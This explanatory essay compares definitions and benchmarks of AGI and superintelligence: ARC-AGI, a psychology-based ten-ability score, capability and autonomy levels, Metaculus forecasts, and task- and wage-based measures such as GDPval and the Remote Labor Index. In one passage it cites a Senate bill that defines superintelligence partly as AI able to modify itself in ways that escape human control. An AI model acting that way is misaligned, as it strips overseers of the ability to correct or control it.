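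Chollet's full formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so it can't be calculated exactly either. He therefore published a test alongside it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. As Dynamically Typed's *Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* explains, the changes range from counting objects to extending a line that bounces off the edges. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as what an object is, and avoid learned symbols like arrows, which keeps the priors roughly equal for everyone. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret so developers couldn't prepare for them.

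The original ARC measured skill on unfamiliar puzzles but not how much experience the system used. ARC-AGI-3, the current version, comes closer to the formula. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, gave the games to about 500 members of the public and counted their actions, as it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it.

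OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But it doesn't call GPT-6 Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The test also differs from Chollet's formula, because it counts only actions taken during the game and leaves out everything the model learned in training. If that training counted in full as priors or experience, the model would look far less efficient than a person. Designing games that need only core knowledge reduces this problem, but it can't show how much a model gained from practice on similar games.

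A forecaster can predict when AI will reach a given score on a given version of ARC-AGI. But ARC Prize designs each version to expose what current AI still can't do, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. A forecast of "AGI by ARC Prize's definition" couldn't be resolved until the organization could no longer devise harder tests, which depends partly on its ingenuity. Learning efficiency may also be only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts it as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it.

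### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and breaks this down into tests worth 100 points in total. The breakdown is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many tests and using factor analysis, which finds groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together. They infer an underlying ability from each group.

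Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for AI and gave each of them 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Discovering rules, adapting to feedback |
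| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Mostly sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly made-up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mostly perception and visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

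Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, 22 were for the three kinds of memory. It lost all ten points for long-term storage, whose tasks include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day and summarizing the ending of a novel draft from the day before. Its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came mainly from reasoning, mathematics, sound and vision.

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they had written that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within the next year, a forecast that is hard to check without scores for models released since then. Anyone may grade a model from the task descriptions, but the descriptions vary in precision, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

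The test's standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. To get full marks, an AI must, among other things, do calculus, give the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and explain the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults can do one of these, but probably few can do them all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent represents mastery across all the tested abilities, which is more than a college education provides. An AI could therefore match most graduates and still not meet their definition of AGI.

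### What the average hides

Suppose an AI scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on a tenth, long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean of 90 percent would put it close to AGI, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is zero, the same as for an AI with no abilities at all.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against using the ordinary (arithmetic) average because it lets strengths make up for failures. In people, reasoning relies on working memory and learning relies on long-term memory, so a complete failure in one ability limits the others. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. The average is arithmetic at *p* = 1, geometric at 0 and harmonic at −1, and lower values of *p* penalize low scores more. Fourati's score is the average result over that whole range. It lowers GPT-4 from 27 percent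 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 percent to 24. The 58 percent is one point above the figure in Hendrycks and colleagues' current version.

Stricter averages also have faults. The geometric mean is zero for an AI with nine perfect scores and one zero, just as it is for an AI that can't do anything. If the first AI improves its tenth score from 0 to 1 percent, its geometric mean rises from 0 to 63 percent. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing them with 1 percent instead would give about 39 percent. The choice of substitute has no psychological meaning, yet it affects GPT-5's result more than any of the model's real abilities does.

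Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to the 18 percent that a stronger version of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and the model could easily have scored 50 percent on a third test.

Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated much of the criticism. They say that an AI with a score of 90 percent but no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it. They recommend publishing all ten scores and warn that the total alone could mislead. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

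The choice of average affects how close AI seems to be to AGI, and so affects any forecast that extends the trend. It doesn't affect when AGI arrives, because any of these averages reaches 100 percent only when all ten abilities do, whatever their weights. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their ordinary averages reaches 100 percent in early 2029, while one through Fourati's scores reaches it in mid-2036. Two models are far too few for a serious forecast, but the seven-year difference comes entirely from the averaging.

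### Human abilities as a yardstick for machines

Using a theory of human intelligence to grade machines is also controversial. In 2007 Legg and Hutter criticized an earlier proposal to give AI standard intelligence tests. Using them means assuming that the test-taker isn't just a collection of special programs for answering typical test questions. This is safe to assume about a person, but a computer might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

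Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. Their definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they advise graders to reword questions or use new ones in case a developer has trained on the originals. They also argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start.

Fresh questions make cheating harder, but they don't show that the ten abilities are the right ones to test in a machine. Factor analysis groups abilities by how people differ from one another. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the rest, which is largely why a few scores can summarize a person. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a pattern that would suggest brain damage in a person. Its score in one area is therefore a poor guide to its other abilities, including any that the tests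 leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their list isn't exhaustive and that other collections of tasks are possible.

Google DeepMind has since produced one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues including Legg (2026), draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to describe AI in terms of human cognitive abilities. A blog post about the framework, Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), lists ten abilities: perception, generation (of text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. DeepMind offers the list as a hypothesis about what will matter for general intelligence. When it announced the framework in March 2026, it also launched a public competition to build the tests.

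Only some of these abilities match those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who give mathematics and speed 10 points each. DeepMind lists neither as a separate ability. It does list metacognition and social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for metacognition and spread social skills across several categories. An AI might therefore meet one standard years before the other, even though both lists have ten items and come from research on people.

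### What a forecaster gains, and what a score leaves out

A list of abilities lets a forecaster estimate a date for each one and see which is likely to come last. If the pass mark is 100 percent, AGI arrives only when the last ability reaches it. Suppose each of the ten abilities has a 90 percent chance of reaching full marks by 2030. If the ten chances are independent, the probability that all ten do is only about 35 percent. If a single advance would decide all ten, the probability is 90 percent. A forecaster who is optimistic about every ability can therefore still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

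A high score doesn't mean that AI can do most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they leave out physical skills and specialist know-how. They define separate milestones for "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and "Recursive AI", which does all the work of AI research by itself. They say that these systems could arrive before or after AGI.

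Economic effects could come first partly because developers can work around a missing ability. A model with no long-term memory can reread its notes or a whole set of program files each time it starts work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the real ability. They expect rereading to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context. But an employer may not care how the AI remembers if the work gets done, so AI could take over a great deal of office work while still scoring zero for memory storage.

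Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that tests mostly measure competence in "closed worlds", where the task is clear and someone knows the answer. Much human work involves conflicting goals, missing information and unwritten rules. Test scores also give little indication of how long an AI would need to learn a job. A well-educated adult needs years of training to become a surgeon or a tax lawyer, and an AI with a perfect score might need as long or might learn the job in an afternoon.

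## Graded levels of capability, up to superintelligence

A test score can't show when AGI has arrived until someone sets a pass mark, and people will disagree about where to set it. Some authors therefore set several. The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which compares nine existing definitions and proposes levels that could accommodate many of them. The idea comes from the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss a partly self-driving car without first agreeing on what counts as self-driving.

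### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does at that standard. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
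|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator | Online crowd of human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
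| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, so they placed ChatGPT on their grid as an Emerging AGI.

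Morris and colleagues aren't consistent about how many tasks "most" means. They accept a system that passes the majority of some future benchmark, then suggest that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. Suppose an AI reaches the Expert level on 55 of 100 tasks, Competent on another 35 and only Emerging on the last 10. It is an Expert AGI if the required share is just over half, a Competent AGI if the share is 90 percent, and an Emerging AGI if it is 95 percent. Morris and colleagues call the right share an open research question, and they don't list the tasks either.

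Even a system that does only one thing is hard to rate. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But their own definition of Expert requires reaching the 90th percentile of people who can draw, which is a higher standard. In their view, the model fell short of level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because few users could write prompts that got the best results.

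### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, because a capable AI doesn't have to work alone. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, at level 2 a consultant that helps when asked, and at level 3 an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose among them, and a driving school, for example, may want a car with no automation.

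Separating capability from autonomy matters for definitions such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". An AI might have all the necessary skills and still not meet that definition because its developer keeps a person in charge.

AI systems can also become highly autonomous before they become generally capable. Morris and colleagues thought that leading the work would probably require an Expert AGI, although an Exceptional narrow system might also manage it. Three years later, in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mentioned an AI-run conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet they described current models as not general enough to be AGI, by which they mean roughly the Competent level. A forecaster who had expected AI to lead large software projects only after it became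 a general expert would have predicted this too late.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, grades AI by the role it can play:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

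At the time, OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2. The list has no percentiles, and some of its levels are very loosely defined. AI has already met a literal reading of level 4, since Genewein and colleagues' examples of recent AI work include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Level 5 could mean doing the work of a family bakery or of a multinational.

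Each level of OpenAI's scale doesn't necessarily include the one below. An AI might make discoveries in mathematics but be unreliable at booking travel, so forecasters can't assume that agents will come before innovators. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on the scale, and pointed out that DeepMind's scale doesn't include the work of an organization.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

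Shane Legg, who co-wrote both DeepMind papers, uses a shorter scale in interviews. The Decoder describes it as running from minimal AGI (typical human ability) through full AGI (the whole human range) to artificial superintelligence.

In 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His median is therefore no later than 2027. If he still expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and minimal AGI arrives in 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033.

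*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also distinguishes weak from full AGI, but its full AGI must do roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better without any help or oversight. Legg's description has no condition about oversight.

Full AGI also fits awkwardly on the 2023 scale. An AI that could match the best physicists and composers, and everyone else at their own specialties, would be at or just below the Superhuman level, which Morris and colleagues equate with superintelligence. In their 2026 paper, Legg and his colleagues reserve that term for something much stronger.

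### Whom a superintelligence has to beat

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design a better one, which would then design a better one still. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

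Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but his conclusion seems to require more, because people design computers in large teams that share their work. A machine that is better than any individual engineer at designing computers might still be worse than the whole industry, unless many copies of it can work together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition from 2014 is less clear about the comparison. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definition, which requires an intellect to go far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. "Humans" could mean typical people, the best people or everyone together. Bostrom also described three forms that superintelligence could take:

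- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far better at thinking.

These forms could arrive at different times. An AI that works a thousand times as fast as a competent researcher would do a century of research in about five weeks, yet it might never have an idea that the researcher couldn't have had.

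Writers often change the human standard they compare AI against without noticing. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) rightly criticizes the interchangeable use of "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence". But it paraphrases Bostrom's superintelligence as superior to "humanity", while its own definition requires the AI to exceed "the best human brains".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together.

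A US Senate bill from the previous month, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sets a much lower standard. It counts an AI as "artificial superintelligence" if it matches human performance across most domains, can work autonomously for long periods, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many researchers would call an AI with those abilities AGI.

| Definition | Whom the AI must beat |
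|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", without saying which |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every person, one at a time |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2023 | Any person or group of people |
| Senate bill, 2025 | Nobody, since matching human performance is enough |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | "All humans", singly or together |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts working together |

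Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed definition of superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. With 30,000 experts, the AI would have to surpass 300,000 person-years of work in about a year.

The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, people could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling an AI superintelligent once help from a large group of people no longer improved its performance. They rejected this partly because people might keep improving their own abilities with AI, which would push the threshold much further away.

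If superintelligence means outperforming large groups of people rather than every individual, its forecast date is later, and how much later depends on whether copies of an AI can cooperate. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the budget for running one copy today would cover about 1,000 copies in five years. If those copies work together as well as a good research institute, an AI that beats every individual could soon beat large groups. If they mostly repeat one another's ideas and mistakes, that step could take much longer.

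*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that "superintelligence" is a more useful term than "AGI", because AI's abilities arrive unevenly and there will be no clear moment when AGI has been achieved. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks. Such a high standard makes the clear cases clearer, but unevenness is still a problem, because an AI could vastly outperform people at 80 percent of tasks and remain mediocre at the rest. People would then argue over what counts as "virtually all" tasks, as they now argue over "most" tasks in definitions of AGI.

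### Months from weak AGI to superintelligence

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about how many months will separate the first "weak" AGI from the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026 the median forecast was 28.1 months, down from 32.6 a year earlier, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 8.45 to 117 months.

The interval between weak AGI and superintelligence depends on what counts as superintelligence. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a superintelligence must be able to do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including physical tasks, for which it may design robots. This standard compares AI with top individuals, so Genewein and colleagues' definition should give a longer interval.

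A similar question on Metaculus asks about a "superintelligent oracle", which usually means a system that answers questions rather than acting in the world. In October 2025 its median was 22.4 months, about a third shorter than the interval for superintelligent AI. The difference was larger in November 2024, when the estimates were 42.2 months for superintelligent AI and 19.7 months for the oracle. Different groups of forecasters answered the two questions, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

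The starting point matters just as much, because an easier definition of AGI makes the advance to superintelligence appear slower even when the forecast for superintelligence stays the same. Metaculus defines weak AGI as a system that passes a short list of tests. In October 2026, the median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027, and adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. If AGI instead arrived with the language models of 2023, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig believe, the interval to the same date would be more than six years.

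Metaculus has another question, with stricter tests, about the first "general AI system", and its median was November 2030. This conflicts with the other forecasts, which together put superintelligence about ten months earlier, even though an AI as good as the best people at every task should pass the general AI tests. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and about 1,900 people forecast general AI, compared with 357 for the interval. Still, the 28-month figure is hard to use without deciding which of these forecasts to believe.

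In their older survey, Müller and Bostrom asked how soon AI would go from their version of HLMI, which matches a typical person in most professions, to greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that this would happen within two years, and 75 percent within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 90 percent among participants from an AGI conference and 50 percent among the most cited AI authors. These answers imply a longer interval than the one on Metaculus, even though the survey's starting point is probably more demanding and its end point leaves out some professions. Part of the difference must therefore come from beliefs about how fast AI improves, which have changed a great deal since 2013.

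### Whether levels settle disputes

Levels are most useful for comparing definitions of AGI, because people who seem to disagree about whether it has arrived may be talking about different levels. On the 2023 scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already exists refers to level 1. Legg's original definition fits level 2 best, and Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4.

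The benefit shrinks as scales multiply, because the same level number means different things on different scales. Level 3 is an Expert AGI for Morris and colleagues and an agent for OpenAI. In *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), it is "Ultimate AGI", which can improve itself toward a vague goal without human help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) calls its level 3 "Baby AGI". Other authors grade AI only on its ability to do AI research. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

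More exact thresholds still require judgment. For level 2, the Kardashev-style scale requires a week of continuous self-improvement in at least one domain, but somebody must choose the domain and the measure of improvement. The scale also allows the thresholds in each domain to become stricter over time, so a forecast made under this year's thresholds might be wrong under next year's.

Fletcher and Khan object that Morris and colleagues' levels do not settle which tasks should count or how to sample them. In later Google DeepMind work that supports this objection, Burnell and Kelly describe the levels as a first step and say that the field still lacks an empirical basis for measuring progress. Their list of cognitive abilities is meant to provide one.

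The missing task list affects every level, so adding levels doesn't make that dispute worse, but each new level needs its own boundary. These extra boundaries are worth defining when one forecaster dates several levels using the same tasks and the same comparison with people, because readers can then see how quickly that forecaster expects AI to move from one level to the next. Two forecasters who share only the level names may be dating different events.

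## The share of jobs, tasks and wages that AI can take over

Every scale of AI capability needs a list of tasks, and paid work is an obvious source. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses this approach, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours, wages or jobs, and the same AI can exceed half by one of these measures and fall far short of half by another.

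### Four ways to count "most"

In a hypothetical economy, 25 people each work 40 hours a week. Together they do 100 tasks, and AI outperforms them at 60. Those 60 tasks take 400 hours a week and pay $18 an hour. The other 40 take 600 hours and pay $28 an hour. Nearly everyone does both kinds of task, and only two people have jobs consisting entirely of tasks that AI does better.

| Unit | AI's part | Share |
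|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Hours | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Wages | $7,200 of $24,000 | 30% |
| Whole jobs | 2 of 25 | 8% |

This AI meets the charter's definition only if we count tasks. The words "economically valuable" suggest weighting work by money, and wages are the natural choice for that. But wages leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and they depend on a skill's scarcity as well as its usefulness.

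AI's share of wages could exceed its share of tasks if it took over programming, law and finance before lower-paid work such as cleaning and nursing. The share of whole jobs is more predictable, because a job counts only if AI can do every task in it. If everyone works the same hours, AI's share of jobs therefore can't exceed its share of hours.

The meaning of "most" affects when one of the promises in OpenAI's charter takes effect. OpenAI commits to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is a timeline forecast. If AI's share of tasks passes 50 percent years before its share of wages does, the promise takes effect years earlier when "most" is measured by tasks rather than wages.

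OpenAI uses another definition in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, where the term means AI that is "generally smarter than humans". This wording doesn't mention work or give forecasters anything to count.

### Which year's work

The list of tasks also needs a date. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of what those farmers did by hand. If the list dated from 1800, machines would have passed a threshold of "most tasks" long ago. People kept working as food became cheap and new occupations appeared.

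Updating the list causes the opposite problem. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for $30 of every $100 in wages, and the price of those tasks falls by 90 percent. AI does 30 percent of the work at the old prices, but its output is worth only $3 at the new ones. If the displaced workers have found new tasks and total wages are back at $100, AI's share is about 3 percent. Measured this way, AI's share could stay below half even as AI takes over one set of tasks after another.

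Some forecasters avoid this by fixing the list. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about tasks people were "currently" paid to do, and *Forecasting AI Progress* also specifies what humans can do "currently". The charter doesn't specify a year. The definition of FAOL doesn't either, so some of Grace and colleagues' respondents may have included occupations that don't exist yet.

The base year may matter less as the percentage approaches 100. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, point out that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably be general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared. This seems right if the AI has broad skills, but it fails if developers have trained it heavily on today's jobs. The argument is less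 helpful for a 50 percent milestone, because an AI could reach it with much narrower skills.

Lists of paid work can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining tasks in new ways.

### Cognitive tasks weighted by value

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, settled more of these questions than the charter does. His milestones take the form "AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks", with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Three of the words have special meanings:

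- A "cognitive" task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. It includes a plumber's interpretation of what they see, but not the turning of the wrench.
- "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their software and routines to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- To "automate" a task, AI must be able to do it, and there must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it now.

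Because Davidson weights tasks by value, he can convert percentages into money. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so 20 percent of their work was worth about $10 trillion a year. He admits that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought 5 percent was too low because one success, such as self-driving vehicles, might reach it, and 50 percent was too high because AI might already be transforming society by then.

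Davidson's model gave a median year of 2043 for reaching 100 percent and a median of about three years to get there from 20 percent. When he assumed that training such an AI would take far less computation, the median year moved to 2033 and the interval shrank to less than two years. If progress is this fast, it hardly matters whether "most" means 51 percent or 90 percent. But Davidson was very unsure about the interval, estimating a 10 percent chance that it would last less than about four months and a 10 percent chance that it would last more than 20 years.

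He also lists problems that his definition doesn't solve. The share of tasks that AI can perform is hard to measure, the economy keeps adding new tasks, and the share depends on how much the AI is allowed to cost.

Summaries of a forecast can easily change its unit from cognitive tasks to jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the starting point as AI that can do 20 percent of "all human jobs" by value. The change matters because an AI could do all of a plumber's cognitive tasks and the plumber would still have a job.

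### Asking experts about several percentages

Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems, taken together, would be able to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. This table gives the median answers in years from 2018.

| Share of human tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
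|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |

The even-chance dates are therefore 2028 for 50 percent of all tasks, 2043 for 90 percent and 2068 for 99 percent. The step from 90 to 99 percent takes 25 years, compared with 15 years for the step from 50 to 90 percent. Five respondents gave answers that implied AI would never reach 50 percent, and 15 gave answers that implied it would never reach 99 percent.

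This 40-year spread is much longer than Davidson's three years. Part of the difference must come from beliefs about the pace of progress, but the two forecasts also cover different tasks. Gruetzemacher's respondents had to consider everything people were paid to do, and the last few percent probably include a lot of awkward manual work. Davidson leaves out the physical part of that work.

The survey counted "unique" tasks, so a task that employs ten people counts as much as one that employs a million. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as replacing people in at least half of "economically useful work". In the imaginary economy above, the 60 percent of tasks that AI could do accounted for only 30 percent of wages, so the date when AI can do half of all tasks may be much too early an estimate of when it can do half of all work.

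Estimates of what AI could already do also depend on the unit. In 2018, the median respondent to Gruetzemacher's survey thought AI could feasibly do 21.5 percent of human tasks. Five years later, Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks by value. AI had improved in between, so the drop must come from the difference in measurement or from a large error in at least one of the estimates.

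### Remote work as a narrower target

Many forecasters leave out physical work, so the milestone doesn't depend on progress in robotics. A popular version is the "drop-in remote worker", a phrase that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner spread in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He meant an AI that joins a company as a new employee would, learns how things work there, messages colleagues, uses the same software and completes projects that take weeks. This is stricter than Davidson's "readily", which allows the employer up to a year to reorganize the work around the AI.

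The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. An AI that did all of these jobs perfectly would still not be doing most work by either measure, unless it also took over parts of other jobs. An AI that could do 60 percent of remote work, measured by wages, would cover only about 28 percent of all wages. OpenAI's charter makes no exception for physical work, so a forecast of when AI could replace remote workers doesn't predict when it would meet the charter's definition of AGI.

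Dropping physical work from a definition brings the forecast date forward by an amount that depends on how long after remote work the forecaster expects AI to master manual work. A forecaster who expects remote work in 2030 and manual work in 2040 will move the date by ten years, while one who expects AI to solve robotics soon after office work will barely move it. Neither Grace nor Gruetzemacher asked respondents for both dates, so their surveys can't show the size of the effect.

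### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two sets of tests released in October 2025 measure how well AI does real computer-based work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI looked at the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of US output and, in each, picked the occupations with the highest total earnings among those where at least 60 percent of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

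Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They bought past projects from freelancers, mostly through Upwork, each with the client's brief and the finished work. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version of the work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
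| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest score found | 74% (February 2026) | 21.25% (October 2026) |

The GDPval scores include ties. If a tie counts as half a win, an AI exactly as good as the experts would score around 50 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of comparisons and tied 14 percent, which puts it above parity. OpenAI has since announced a much stronger model in *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives results for several other tests of professional work but not for GDPval.

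In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent on the RLI and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent, a difference of one project in 240. Scores had risen more than eightfold in a year, partly because the models improved and partly because the testing setup changed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, runs from July onward used a stronger harness, with up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result. The spending limit was $50 to $150 per project, up from $30 in the original setup described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

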